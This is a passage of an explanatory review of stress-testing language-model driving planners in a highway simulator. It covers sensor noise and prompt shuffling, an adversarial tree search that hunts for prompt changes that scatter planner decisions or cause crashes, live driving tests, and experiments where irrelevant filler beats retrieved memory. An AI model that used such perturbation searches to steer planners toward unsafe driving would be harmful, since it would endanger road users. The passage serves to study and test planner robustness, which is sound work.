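Noise of this size will almost never shift a car's position into the wrong lane. Lanes are 4 m wide, so a car in the middle of one is 2 m, or ten standard deviations, from the line. The phrases that assign each car to a lane are also unchanged.

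### Faults that the noise leaves out

Perception software can make much larger errors than these. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger errors in the written scene descriptions for LMDrive: distance errors of up to 5 m in either direction, speed errors of up to 30 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of missing a road user.

In the example frame, errors of this size would change what a sensible driver does. If the software overestimated the speed of car 584 by 30 per cent, it would report 25.32 m/s instead of 19.48 m/s. The ego vehicle is travelling at 24.78 m/s, so the car ahead would seem to be pulling away. If the software missed car 584, the lane ahead would look empty and accelerating would look reasonable. If each car had an independent 20 per cent chance of being missed, only about a third of descriptions would include all five neighbouring cars (0.8⁵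 ≈ 0.33).

No planner that relies on the text alone can correct such errors reliably, however well it reasons. When an error changes the planner's action, the perception software is at fault. Li and colleagues found that their richer descriptions improved LMDrive's driving despite the errors, but LMDrive also receives camera and lidar data, which gave it another source of information about a car that the text left out.

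Delay can do as much harm as noise. If the whole description of the example frame were half a second old, the gap to car 584 would look 2.65 m longer than it was. If only the other cars' positions were that old, car 584 would appear 9.74 m behind its true position, roughly level with the ego vehicle.

Real errors also tend to last. A misaligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole journey, and a car behind a lorry can stay hidden for several seconds. If misses were independent, a planner with a 20 per cent miss rate would miss the same car in five consecutive decisions only about once in 3,000 such sequences. A replay test cannot capture the difference between lasting and independent errors, because the model processes each frame separately.

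Chakraborty and colleagues did include missing agents in another test, in which a simulated robot crossed a crowd and their automated search could remove people from the description.

Testing a single level of noise is also a limitation, because more disturbance does not always make a language model perform worse. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied several disturbances one at a time. When a small or moderate part of a map was hidden, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply, while Gemini 3 Pro did fairly well and even improved at intermediate levels. A result at a standard deviation of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 2, or with another model.

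Faulty input can also defeat planners without a language model, so it is useful to compare the two kinds. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a scripted planner on robot manipulation tasks. In 60 matched pairs of trials, which covered normal conditions as well as physical and perceptual faults, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the same 27. *Alpha* takes this as evidence that the language model's reasoning was not at fault, but it could also mean that the conditions decided the outcome regardless of the planner. For highway driving, researchers could make a similar comparison by giving the same altered frames to the simulator's own driver model and measuring how much its braking changes.

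### Why order and wording affect a language model

Shuffling changes the order of the facts in a prompt but not the facts themselves, so its effect is harder to excuse than that of noise or missing fields. A conventional planner stores each number under a name, such as the speed of car 584, and the order in which the numbers arrive doesn't affect its calculation. A language model takes in a sequence of word fragments, and each fragment's position is part of the input, so the same facts in a different order are a different input. Training may teach the model to treat both orders alike, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

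The model also writes its reasoning one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the earlier ones. If it picks the wrong car as the one ahead, it can do the subtraction that follows correctly and still choose the wrong action.

The order in which the prompts list the cars may also matter. The original description of the example frame lists cars 696, 584, 904, 32 and 504, from nearest to farthest, and the printed few-shot example is also sorted this way. After shuffling, the farthest car comes first and car 584, which the ego vehicle is about to hit, comes third. A model that relies most on the top of the list would do well on the original and worse on the shuffled version, even though the facts are the same. The experiment does not test this explanation, but one could do so by keeping the cars sorted by distance and shuffling only the details within each entry.

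The mismatch between a shuffled description and the few-shot examples, which keep the original order, is a less likely cause. It might confuse a model, but it cannot be the main reason for Llama's changes, because the examples made Llama more consistent under every alteration, including shuffling.

Examples may even help when the lane details are missing. Without phrases such as "ahead of you", the model has to work out from the coordinates which cars are in front, and the printed instructions don't explain that the first coordinate runs along the road. The examples keep their full descriptions, so they still pair larger first coordinates with the word "ahead".

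That dependence on familiar words appears in other planning tasks too. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) argues that language models exploit commonsense cues in a task description and do not reason equally well with every vocabulary. A conventional symbolic solver gives the same answer whatever its variables are called. The paper's method searches for replacement names that make even strong language-model planners fail.

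Li and colleagues measured how much the arrangement of a driving description matters when its facts stay the same. They compared three kinds of text for LMDrive: its standard short messages, a description with exact distances and speeds, and the same description with linking words that connect the planned manoeuvre to the hazards. A linked version might read "Turn left, but yield to the pedestrian at 12 m." The added facts raised the driving score by 6.17 points. The linking words accounted for an estimated 39 per cent of the total gain, or about 4 more points.

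The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 71 per cent. On a version of LMDrive with additional training, the share was 14 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The total gain also depended on large improvements on a few routes. The fully linked text beat the standard messages on 5 of 16 routes, did worse on 7 and roughly tied on 4. Arrangement probably matters, but in this test it mattered less than the facts.

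In models that drive from images, wording can interfere with decisions that should depend on the road. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Adding rain, fog or snow to the scene often didn't change their decisions, but subtle changes in the question led to wrong ones. Some models, for instance, confused whether a vehicle should or should not stop. Unlike shuffling, adding "not" changes the question's meaning and therefore the correct answer, but these models lost track of that change.

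*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had already tested the effect of order on planning problems. In one test, it gave a model a solved problem and then the same problem with the facts of its goal in a different order. The old plan still worked, and a program could check whether the model's new plan did too. The highway experiment has no such check, although the simulator could supply one.

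## Automated search for the input changes that unsettle a planner

Hand-picked changes cover only the combinations that someone thinks to try. To find the combinations that lead to crashes, Chakraborty and colleagues also applied adaptive stress testing, in which a search program uses the result of each trial to identify which disturbances make a system fail.

### A method from aircraft safety

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test collision avoidance systems for aircraft. Dangerous encounters are rare, so nearly all randomly simulated flights are uneventful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the method helped develop ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision avoidance system then in use. The testers obtained prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, searched for the most likely ways two or three simulated aircraft could nearly collide,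 and reported their findings to the developers.

The words "most likely" are essential, because almost any system fails under absurd conditions, and developers mainly need to know about failures that could really happen. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the reward that steers the search towards those failures:

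- At each step before the end of a run, the search program receives log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the likelihood of the disturbance *a* that it chose. Unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the system fails, the program receives 0.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, −*α* − *β* × distance, where the distance measures how far the system was from failing.

Logarithms add where probabilities multiply. The highest total therefore belongs to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

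Julian and colleagues applied this to a simulated Cessna that taxied at 5 m/s while a neural network steered it from one camera image per second. The search could alter every pixel slightly, and a run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centre of the taxiway. In the simplest version, with pixel changes of up to 2.7 per cent of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8 per cent it found a failure that took 26 consecutive altered images, and at 4 per cent it found one that took 11. The shorter sequence was more likely (a log-likelihood of about −98, against −126) because it needed fewer disturbances, even though each one was less likely.

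*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method, previously used for aircraft, to cars. It also compared deep reinforcement learning with tree search, and found that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures and was more efficient. Chakraborty and colleagues still use tree search, but they note that their method would work with other learning algorithms.

### One frozen frame and nine possible changes

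Their version tests a single moment of driving instead of a whole run. It works like this:

1. The researchers freeze the simulation at one frame.
2. The search program, which they call the adversary, sets the driving style to conservative or aggressive.
3. It then makes one further change at a time. It can hide all positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details, remove the few-shot examples, add noise, or shuffle the order of the details. With the two styles, that makes nine possible changes.
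4. After each change, the prompt generator writes five prompts with the current settings, and the planner answers each one.
5. The program scores the five answers by diversity, entropy or harm. The adversary's reward is the rise in that score since the previous change.
6. The program stores the answers and reuses them whenever the search comes back to the same settings.

A perturbation state is a complete combination of settings. If it includes noise or shuffling, the five prompts all differ. Otherwise they are identical, and any disagreement among the responses comes from the model's randomness.

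One of Llama's frames shows how the rewards work. With the conservative style and no examples, Llama's five answers had a diversity of 0.88. Shuffling the details made all five answers the same, so diversity dropped to 0 and the adversary's reward was −0.88. Then hiding the lane details raised diversity to 0.94, for a reward of +0.94.

The starting score is 0, so the rewards along any path add up to the score of its last state (here 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.94 = 0.94). If the search weights early and late gains equally, it looks for a bad final combination, and the combinations along the way don't affect the total. This is a little awkward for long paths, because a path of maximum length always ends with noise, shuffled details, no examples and one visible field, and only eight states fit that description (two styles times four fields). Chakraborty and colleagues avoid much of this problem by analysing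 every state the search visited, not just the last state on the best path.

This reward has no likelihood term. The researchers suggest penalising changes that imitate rare sensor faults, but their current version treats the loss of every speed value as no less likely than slight noise. The search therefore looks for the most unsettling input, whereas the aircraft tests looked for the most likely failure. An engineer who wants to know how often a real car would meet such an input needs separate data on sensor faults.

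A search that freezes the frame also misses failures that build up over time. The Cessna left the taxiway only after a series of altered images, which a search over single images could not have found. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their search does not control the other cars over several steps.

Reusing stored answers saves a great deal of computing, but it leaves the scores more exposed to chance. Tree search normally reduces the effect of randomness by trying the same branch repeatedly and averaging the results. With stored answers, a combination that happened to get five scattered answers keeps that score however many times the search returns to it.

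### How the tree search decides what to try

The search arranges the possible changes as a tree. The root is the frame before any change, each branch is one change, and each branch point, or node, is the perturbation state that results from the changes so far. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree a little with each iteration. Julian and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which amounts to four steps:

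1. **Select.** Start at the root and follow existing branches, choosing at each node the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the branch's average result so far, *N* the number of visits to the node, *n* the number of times the search has taken that branch, and *c* a constant.
2. **Expand.** At some node, add a branch that the search has not tried there before.
3. **Roll out.** From the new node, continue with randomly chosen changes up to a fixed depth, to get a rough idea of what lies beyond it.
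4. **Update.** Add the result to the average of every branch on the path.

The square-root term gives rarely tried branches a bonus. Suppose the search has visited a node four times, *c* is 1, and there are two branches. "Hide speeds" has an average score of 0.5 over three tries, and "add noise" scored 0.3 on its only try. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 for hiding speeds and 0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48 for adding noise, so the search tries noise next. If that try scores 0.7, the average for noise rises to 0.5.

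Progressive widening adds a new branch to a node when the node has fewer than *kN*^*α* branches, where *N* is the number of visits to the node and *k* and *α* are constants (this *α* is unrelated to the penalty above). With *k* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, a node has two branches after 4 visits and four after 16. Without this limit, a search with very many possible changes would try each one once and never look further down the tree. The highway test offers at most seven changes after the choice of style, so this is less of a risk there.

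The technique's full name is double progressive widening, because it can limit both how many changes the search tries and how many outcomes it records for each change. Chakraborty and colleagues need only the limit on changes, since the stored answers give each change a fixed outcome.

### The size of the search

There are 16 × 15 = 240 perturbation states. The style, examples, noise and order each have two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Each of the four sensor fields is either visible or hidden, which gives another 16 combinations, but at least one field has to stay visible, so 15 remain.

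There are many more orders in which the adversary can reach those states. After setting the style, it has 7 choices for the next change, 7 × 6 = 42 for the next two, and so on up to six changes. A seventh would hide the last visible field. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore count

2 × (1 + 7 + 42 + 210 + 840 + 2,520 + 5,040) = 17,320

orders. This is slightly too generous, because some of the counted orders hide all four fields within six changes. Leaving those out gives 12,232. The difference has no effect on the cost, because the planner answers once for each state, regardless of how many orders lead there. As many as 720 orders can lead to the same state.

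Collecting five answers for each of 240 states takes 1,200 model calls per frame, or 24,000 for 20 frames. The researchers estimate that this would use 9 million input tokens (word fragments) and 4.5 million output tokens, and would cost $95 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices. That is only 375 input tokens per call, far fewer than a prompt with instructions, a scene description and three worked examples would need, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

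Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. DeepSeek takes five minutes or more per decision, so 1,200 decisions for a single frame would take at least 100 hours if they ran one after another. The researchers therefore left DeepSeek out of the search and used Qwen to represent more capable models.

With a faster model, though, all 240 states can be tested. A clever search becomes more useful as the list of changes grows, because each extra on/off change doubles the number of states. Ten more would produce 245,760 states, or about 1.2 million calls per frame.

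Chakraborty and colleagues ran both kinds of search. Their full search, "Whole", runs for 1,000 iterations and can apply up to seven changes, including the style. Two partial searches each visit about 60 states, or a quarter of the space. "Shallow" runs for 100 iterations with up to five changes, and "Deep" runs for 64 iterations with up to seven.

### How often the answers scattered

The frames came from ten undisturbed drives per model, with the aggressive style. The researchers picked the 20 moments whose written descriptions were least similar to the rest. This selection is varied but overrepresents unusual moments, so the results don't describe typical driving. Each model was also tested on frames from its own drives, so part of the difference between models could come from the situations each model's driving led to.

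The table gives the average share of visited states in which five answers contained at least three different actions.

| Search | Score that guides it | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | diversity | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deep | diversity | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Shallow | diversity | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Whole | entropy | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Deep | entropy | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
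| Shallow | entropy | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

In the full diversity-guided search, the shares varied little from frame to frame, with standard deviations of 0.04 for Llama, 0.05 for Dolphin and 0.07 for Qwen. The gap between Qwen and the other two is therefore unlikely to come from a few unusual frames.

As in the replay test, chance could account for much of the scatter. If a planner ignored the prompt and picked one action 70 per cent of the time and two others 15 per cent each, five answers from it would include all three actions 28 per cent of the time, close to Qwen's share. If a second such planner accelerated 40 per cent of the time, decelerated 40 per cent, and picked two other actions 10 per cent each, five answers from it would include at least three different actions 59 per cent of the time, close to Llama's share. The real models do respond to their prompts, but these averages alone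 are not enough to show it.

A planner that chooses actions this inconsistently is a bad driver, whether the cause is sensor faults or the model's own randomness. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether Llama should control a car, but an engineer needs to know it to decide what to fix, since better sensors won't help with randomness.

### Did the search find trouble faster?

The same table gives reason to doubt that the search was well guided. The adversary was rewarded for finding scattered answers, so a well-guided search of a quarter of the space should find a higher share of them than the full search. The partial searches found about the same share, which is also what would be expected from picking 60 of the 240 states at random. When diversity guided the search, Qwen's share fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

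The similarity means that a partial search gives a good picture of the whole with a quarter of the work, which Chakraborty and colleagues consider a success, but a random sample would do the same. One likely reason for the weak steering is that 64 or 100 iterations give the search little time to return to promising branches. The random changes in each rollout probably also add many states that the search did not choose for their scores.

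In a later version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues compare their method directly with random search, using Qwen, 20 trees and about 120 visited states per tree. One baseline draws states at random without repeats, and the other builds a tree but picks every change at random. The full search found about 56 scattered states per frame for Qwen, so a random half of the space should contain about 28 of them, and even a perfect search could find at most twice as many.

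The full search found more states than the partial searches did in which a model settled on a different action with little disagreement among its five answers. These reversals matter for safety because each set of answers looks certain on its own, which makes a reversal harder to notice at run time than scattered answers.

Changing the score that guides the search can help find these confident decisions. For Llama, searches guided by harm tended to uncover more of them than searches guided by diversity or entropy. For Qwen, the shallow search gave similar results with harm and with entropy. However, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the harm-guided search only on frames where the model could act without crashing, so it used a different selection of frames from the other searches.

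### Two scenes at opposite ends

For Qwen, the researchers compare the frames with the highest and lowest entropy among 20 shallow, entropy-guided searches. They calculate each frame's entropy over the pooled answers from all its visited states. The median frame scored 1.80 bits.

The highest-scoring frame, at 2.09, shows another car merging close to the ego vehicle. Qwen's answers varied between moving left to make room and slowing down, either of which a sensible driver might do. But in 33 states, roughly half of those the search visited, Qwen gave three or more different actions, so its answers there included at least one besides these two.

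In the lowest-scoring frame, where Qwen's answers were steadiest, the ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane with another car ahead and to the left. For every change the adversary made to the prompt, Qwen's majority answer was to slow down, but its individual replies varied. The pooled entropy was 0.93 bits; it would have been 0 if every answer had been "decelerate". With four actions available in that lane, this means Qwen braked in 65 to 83 per cent of its answers, depending on how the others were distributed.

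In the merging scene, removing positions or speeds made the answers more varied, as expected, but adding sensor noise tended to make them less varied. This complicates the idea that noise unsettles planners, because noise gives the model five different prompts instead of one and so should, if anything, have increased the variety.

There are several possible explanations. The noise is small, and the earlier changes may already have made the answers so varied that diversity had little room to rise. Odd-looking numbers could also push Qwen towards one default action, such as braking. Some disturbance also helped in the grid game of *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, where frequent sudden relocations improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, although less frequent ones could reduce it.

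Noise could also have led Qwen to choose the wrong action consistently. Because the result comes from one scene and one model, it is weak evidence that noise makes planners more consistent, though it is a reason to doubt that noise always makes them less consistent.

The apparent effect of the driving style needs similar caution. The starting score is set to 0 rather than measured, and choosing a style is always the first change. All the variation the model would have shown on the original prompt therefore counts as an effect of the style, which is why the style never gets a negative reward.

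### The same change can have opposite effects

For a different, safety-critical scene, Chakraborty and colleagues list the single changes that most affected Llama's answers in a shallow search guided by diversity.

| Settings before the change | Diversity before | Change | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| conservative, no examples, shuffled | 0 | hide lane details | 0.94 |
| conservative, no examples, shuffled | 0 | add noise | 0.78 |
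| aggressive, no accelerations | 0.49 | hide positions | 0.94 |
| conservative, no examples | 0.88 | shuffle | 0 |
| aggressive, no examples, no accelerations, noise | 0.88 | hide lane details | 0 |
| aggressive, no positions, no accelerations, noise | 0.78 | hide lane details | 0 |

Hiding the lane details took Llama's answers from complete agreement to four different actions in one case, and from three different actions to complete agreement in two others. Noise made Llama's answers more varied here, although it tended to make Qwen's more consistent in the merging scene. Shuffling, which changed unusually many actions in the replay test, made Llama's answers all agree.

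If these effects are real, testing one change at a time can miss them. A tester who hid the lane details under one set of conditions might conclude that Llama needs them, while another tester might conclude the opposite under other conditions. *AgentPerturb*, the test of agents on software tasks, applies each type of disturbance separately and leaves combined disturbances to future work.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. With positions, accelerations and lane details all hidden, Llama had only noisy speeds, so its input did not show how far away any car was or which lane it was in. All five of its answers were "accelerate", so the diversity measure ranks this state among the best in the whole tree.

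The conservative style gave a very different result with other settings. When speeds and lane details were removed and noise was added, Llama chose each of the five actions once in five answers, even though it was still given positions and examples.

Part of this table is probably due to chance, because it shows only the most extreme results from a tree of about 60 states. The second imaginary planner from earlier, which favours accelerating and decelerating equally and ignores its prompt, gives five identical answers about 2 per cent of the time, so a tree of 60 states should contain about one unanimous state by chance. Llama's tree contains at least three, which is more than expected but not very surprising. However, the unanimous answers fit the instructions. Llama answered "accelerate" in both of the listed unanimous states with the aggressive style and "decelerate" in the one with the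 conservative style.

A larger sample would resolve this with little extra work. The researchers could take the most extreme states that the search found and query the planner another 50 times in each. Most effects that were due to chance would then disappear, leaving mainly the real ones.

### Using the results on new frames

Testing the discovered settings on frames the search never used is another way to separate real effects from luck. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with about 55 time steps from five new drives. For each new frame, a program found the searched frame with the most similar description. It then took two sets of changes from that frame's tree, the one with the highest entropy and the one with the lowest, and reran the planner on the new frame with each set applied.

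The settings shifted uncertainty clearly in Qwen and much less in Llama and Dolphin. Qwen's result is the strongest evidence that the search found something real about the model, because luck in one frame would not carry over to another. The researchers also obtained results of this kind from trees guided by diversity, again for all three models.

Chakraborty and colleagues say the effect is weaker because the other two models are unreliable. If a model's answers vary under most settings, few settings make them consistent, so the two sets of changes produce similar results. Chance may also contribute, because the lowest-entropy state in an erratic model's tree may be one where five answers happened to agree, and that agreement would not carry over to the next frame.

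The lookup could also be returning poor matches. It compares descriptions as text, and two descriptions can be nearly identical even if the car ahead is 9.70 m away in one and 29.70 m away in the other. With only 20 frames in the set, the best match may be a rather different traffic situation. The researchers acknowledge that the trees may help little when a new scene is unlike any in the set, and give this as a reason why harm-guided prompts did not cause crashes more consistently in their live driving tests.

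Adding frames mostly takes computing time, but people have to design each new kind of change. The researchers wrote the prompt generator's rules by hand so that every altered description would stay tied to the real traffic state. A language model could write more varied prompts, but it might introduce false facts, and then nobody could tell whether the planner had failed or had just acted on false input. With hand-written rules, the search can find only the weaknesses that the listed changes expose. The list has one alternative order generator, two driving styles and one level of noise, but no paraphrases of the traffic description.

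Every new setting also needs its own generator. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote one for a simulated moon landing and one for a robot that crosses a crowd of 20 people. In the crowd test, the planner answers with a velocity instead of choosing from five actions. Many of the altered prompts led Qwen to pick velocities that pointed away from the goal or towards other people, or that exceeded the robot's speed limit. A program can detect a velocity above the limit from a single answer, without repeated sampling or a reward estimate.

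## Live driving when only the planner's prompt changes

The tree search scores the planner's answers to a frozen frame, so it can find an alarming answer but can't show whether the car would have crashed. The planner might have corrected itself a second later, or the traffic might have moved out of the way. A closed-loop test checks this by letting the planner drive.

### Driving style and examples

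Chakraborty and colleagues first had each model drive with accurate sensors, changing only the driving style and few-shot examples in the prompt. They tested four settings per model and ran five drives for each setting, using different random seeds.

The aggressive style made DeepSeek, Llama and Dolphin drive faster, but not Qwen. Qwen drove more aggressively when the prompt included examples, and it may have copied their decisions. Each of these prompts includes the three stored scenes most similar to the current one, and many of those may end in "accelerate", although the example printed in the paper ends in "decelerate".

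Some researchers study a closed commercial model by experimenting on an open one instead. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because the models they tested drove differently from one another. A tester who had used Llama to predict Qwen's behaviour would have wrongly expected the sentence about driving fast to matter.

Five drives are enough to detect a large change in speed, because each drive yields many speed readings. They provide much less evidence about crashes, since each drive can end in at most one.

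### Driving with prompts from the search

The researchers then used the search results in ten closed-loop episodes, giving Qwen prompts with the best or worst settings from the most similar searched frame. They ranked the settings by the score that had guided the search (harm, entropy or diversity).

Some prompts chosen by harm produced high rewards and others led to crashes, though the researchers found it hard to cause crashes consistently with only 20 searched frames to draw on.

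The paper's appendix attributes the crashes to high speed and mentions them together with the prompts that were supposed to be desirable. Those prompts may have led to the crashes, since the harm measure treats speed as good and a prompt that makes Qwen accelerate therefore looks desirable as long as the car doesn't crash. If so, deploying the "best" prompts would have made the car more dangerous.

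Prompts chosen by entropy made no clear difference to the average reward, whether they came from the most or the least uncertain settings. Choosing them by diversity gave a similar result. This weakens the case for using scattered answers as a danger signal, because settings that scatter Qwen's answers in a frozen frame did not noticeably worsen its driving.

One reason may be that many scattered answers cancel out. A planner that alternates between "accelerate" and "decelerate" stays at roughly the same speed, whereas one that always chooses "accelerate" has an entropy of 0 and soon drives at its maximum speed. Wavering between lane changes is probably riskier than wavering over speed, but both can have the same entropy.

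However, the result is too weak to rule out a link between uncertainty and danger. The researchers compare average rewards, which a crash barely lowers if the car was driving fast beforehand. Counting crashes instead would reveal only a large difference, because there are so few episodes. If one set of prompts led to no crashes in ten episodes, the other would have to lead to at least five for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

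### Past experience against irrelevant text

Jia and Li used far more drives and studied a different part of the prompt, the past scenes that DiLu-style planners retrieve before each decision. These scenes reportedly make driving safer in published systems. But they also make the prompt longer and change its tone, so a safer drive doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the scenes.

Their main experiment works like this:

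1. The planner is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It reads a text description of the traffic once per second and picks one of the five highway-env actions. The temperature is 0, which makes the model choose its most likely answer, and the software stores every reply for reuse.
2. The task is a merge, and an episode ends when the car has passed the ramp, crashes or runs out of time.
3. A planner with memory first drives eight warm-up episodes, from which it collects experiences. The researchers call this collection a pool. They then freeze the pool, so the planner can look up old scenes but can't add new ones.
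4. Every version of the planner drives the same 100 evaluation episodes, which do not overlap with the warm-up.

The table gives the results for the first pool. Safe-and-swift also penalises slow runs, with the planner without memory as the reference for speed.

| Added to the prompt | Collision-free | Safe-and-swift | Mean speed | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.51 | 0.40 | 24.2 m/s | 210 |
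| similar past scenes, as in DiLu | 0.67 | 0.67 | 25.6 m/s | 274 |
| past scenes stored as graphs | 0.66 | 0.45 | 23.2 m/s | 1,038 |
| the car's own last few frames | 0.75 | 0.31 | 22.5 m/s | 527 |
| irrelevant filler | 0.80 | 0.29 | 22.3 m/s | 1,037 |

Both memories appear to help. Because all versions drove the same episodes, Jia and Li could compare them episode by episode with McNemar's test, which ignores episodes where both planners crashed or both survived. The planner with the graph memory survived 24 episodes in which the planner without memory crashed, and crashed in 9 that the other survived. If memory made no difference, each of those 33 episodes would be equally likely to favour either planner, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.4 per cent of the time. After the Holm adjustment for testing several memories, the figure is 4.1 per cent for the graph memory and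 7.3 per cent for the DiLu-style one.

The filler is fixed text that is labelled as irrelevant and contains no driving advice. With it in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini avoided collisions in 80 per cent of episodes, significantly more than with either memory. Across the fillers tested, the rate ranged from 59 to 80 per cent.

The filler that scored 0.80 had an advantage over the graph memory because it gave the planner much more added text to read. Its length matched all the tokens that the graph memory uses, including those in a separate model call that builds the graphs. A shorter filler that matched only what the planner reads scored 0.73, still above both memories, but Jia and Li don't claim that the weaker fillers differ reliably from the memories. The safer conclusion is that neither memory did better than text with no information about driving.

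The wording of the filler also mattered. The researchers removed a statement that the text was safe to ignore from the fillers on two subjects. The collision-free rate fell by 5 percentage points for one subject, which could easily be chance, and by 24 for the other, which is unlikely to be chance.

Irrelevant filler text may prevent crashes by making the planner brake more often early on. "Slower" made up 33 per cent of its early actions without filler and 45 per cent with it. Early braking avoids collisions in this merging task, so anything that makes the planner brake a little more often will look like an improvement in safety. The researchers don't know why filler has this effect, and they say they have not fully separated the effects of length, position, style and the prominence of instructions.

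### Fifteen tokens of caution

If slowing down is what reduces collisions, asking the planner directly to slow down should work even better. Jia and Li added one 15-token sentence telling the planner to drive defensively and to prefer "slower" when uncertain. The collision-free rate rose from 0.51 to 0.98.

The sentence calls for "slower" only in cases of doubt, but 99.9 per cent of the planner's actions were "slower". A script that always slows down, with no language model, also scored 0.98. A script that never changed speed or lane crashed every time, and a ten-line script that kept a gap to the car ahead scored 0.40.

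So the best collision-free rate in the experiment requires no understanding of traffic. The always-slower script fails the safe-and-swift measure, which also reverses the ranking in the table. The filler drops from 0.80 to 0.29 because most of its crash-free runs were slow, while the DiLu-style memory stays at 0.67.

The planner with DiLu-style memory therefore seems to be the best, since it was faster and crashed less than the planner without memory. However, all of these results came from one pool of eight warm-up episodes.

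### Ten draws of experience

Jia and Li treated the pool's contents as random, so they drew nine more pools, each from eight new warm-up episodes. They froze each pool and reran the same 100 evaluation episodes with it.

The first pool was the best of the ten for both memories. With the other nine, the collision-free rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the DiLu-style memory and from 0.08 to 0.48 for the graph memory. All of these rates are below the planner's 0.51 with no memory.

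In a sign test, if each pool were at least as likely to help as to harm, the chance that no more than one of ten pools would help is at most (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or 1.1 per cent. On average, adding a memory lowered the collision-free rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 30. Ten pools are too few to estimate the average precisely, but enough to make its direction fairly clear.

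Larger pools of warm-up episodes made the scores depend less on chance but produced no benefit. With 40 episodes instead of eight, the DiLu-style memory scored 0.54 and 0.60 in two draws, and neither memory differed significantly from having none.

The researchers' best result failed the same test. They had a language model condense each pool into a rulebook of at most eight rules, which the planner read before every decision. The rulebooks from the first five pools each scored 0.97 or 0.98, so the method seemed to work even with a bad draw. Before trying five new pools, the researchers wrote down that a single score below the best filler's would refute this. The rulebooks from the new pools scored 0.98, 0.33, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.23. Across all ten pools, the score closely followed how often the rules made the planner slow down in its first five decisions.

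These results don't prove that DiLu's memory failed in the original experiments, because Wen and colleagues used a different model and their own selection of scenes, and Jia and Li rebuilt the system themselves. An early, faulty version of Jia and Li's DiLu-style memory scored 0.375 instead of 0.67, which would have made their own graph memory look like a clear success. But the original DiLu experiments varied how many scenes were stored, not which ones, so they can't show how much depended on a good selection.

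The same doubt applies to the examples in the central study, because they add advice, length and a particular tone to the prompt all at once. When Qwen drives faster with examples, any of these could be responsible, and telling them apart would require a version of the prompt with equally long but irrelevant text.

### Caution or judgement

A cautious planner and a perceptive one can get the same score in a merge that rewards early braking. Jia and Li therefore built a task to tell them apart, in which the planner follows another car. In half of the 40 episodes, the car ahead taps its brakes twice, recovers each time, and then brakes hard. In the rest, it never brakes hard. The planner passes an episode only if it avoids a collision and covers enough distance, so it can't pass by crawling from the start. A script that knows which kind of car it is following passes every episode, so the task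 is possible.

No version of the planner passed any of the 20 dangerous episodes, but how they failed depended on the pool. With the DiLu-style memory and one pool, the planner drove boldly, passing all the harmless episodes and crashing in all the dangerous ones. With another pool, it drove so timidly that it ran out of time in both kinds of episode.

Including the previous few frames in the prompt didn't help, even though they showed both brake taps, which was enough evidence to tell the two kinds of car apart. The planner slowed down for both kinds. It survived all 20 dangerous episodes but never covered the required distance, and it passed only 9 of the 20 harmless ones.

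This suggests that the added text mostly changed how cautious GPT-4o-mini was overall and did little to help it recognise a particular danger.

These results come from one simulator, and the decisive comparisons use one fairly weak model that decides once per second. Changing the decision rate alone can reverse the effect of memory. In small trials with the favourable pool, the DiLu-style memory raised the collision-free rate by 40 percentage points at one decision every two seconds and by 16 at one per second, but lowered it by 30 at three per second. Since one decision per second is standard in this field, some published benefits of memory may depend on that rate.

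### Small models that prefer to brake

GPT-4o-mini drove cautiously only when its prompt encouraged it to, but some models do so without that encouragement. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* tested two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, driving alone in highway-env for 100 episodes on each of three roads. The prompt gave only four numbers: the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, centre and right lanes. The instructions were to put safety first and to drive at around 30 m/s where that was safe.

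For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional driving program by reinforcement learning, which improves a program through trial and error. The table shows their speed scores converted to metres per second.

| Road | Driver | Collision-free | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 22.3 m/s |
| highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 20.7 m/s |
| highway | trained by trial and error | 89% | 26.8 m/s |
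| highway, faster simulation | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 22.6 m/s |
| highway, faster simulation | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 20.5 m/s |
| highway, faster simulation | trained by trial and error | 79% | 26.4 m/s |
| merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 25.6 m/s |
| merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 21.4 m/s |
| merge | trained by trial and error | 73% | 27.4 m/s |

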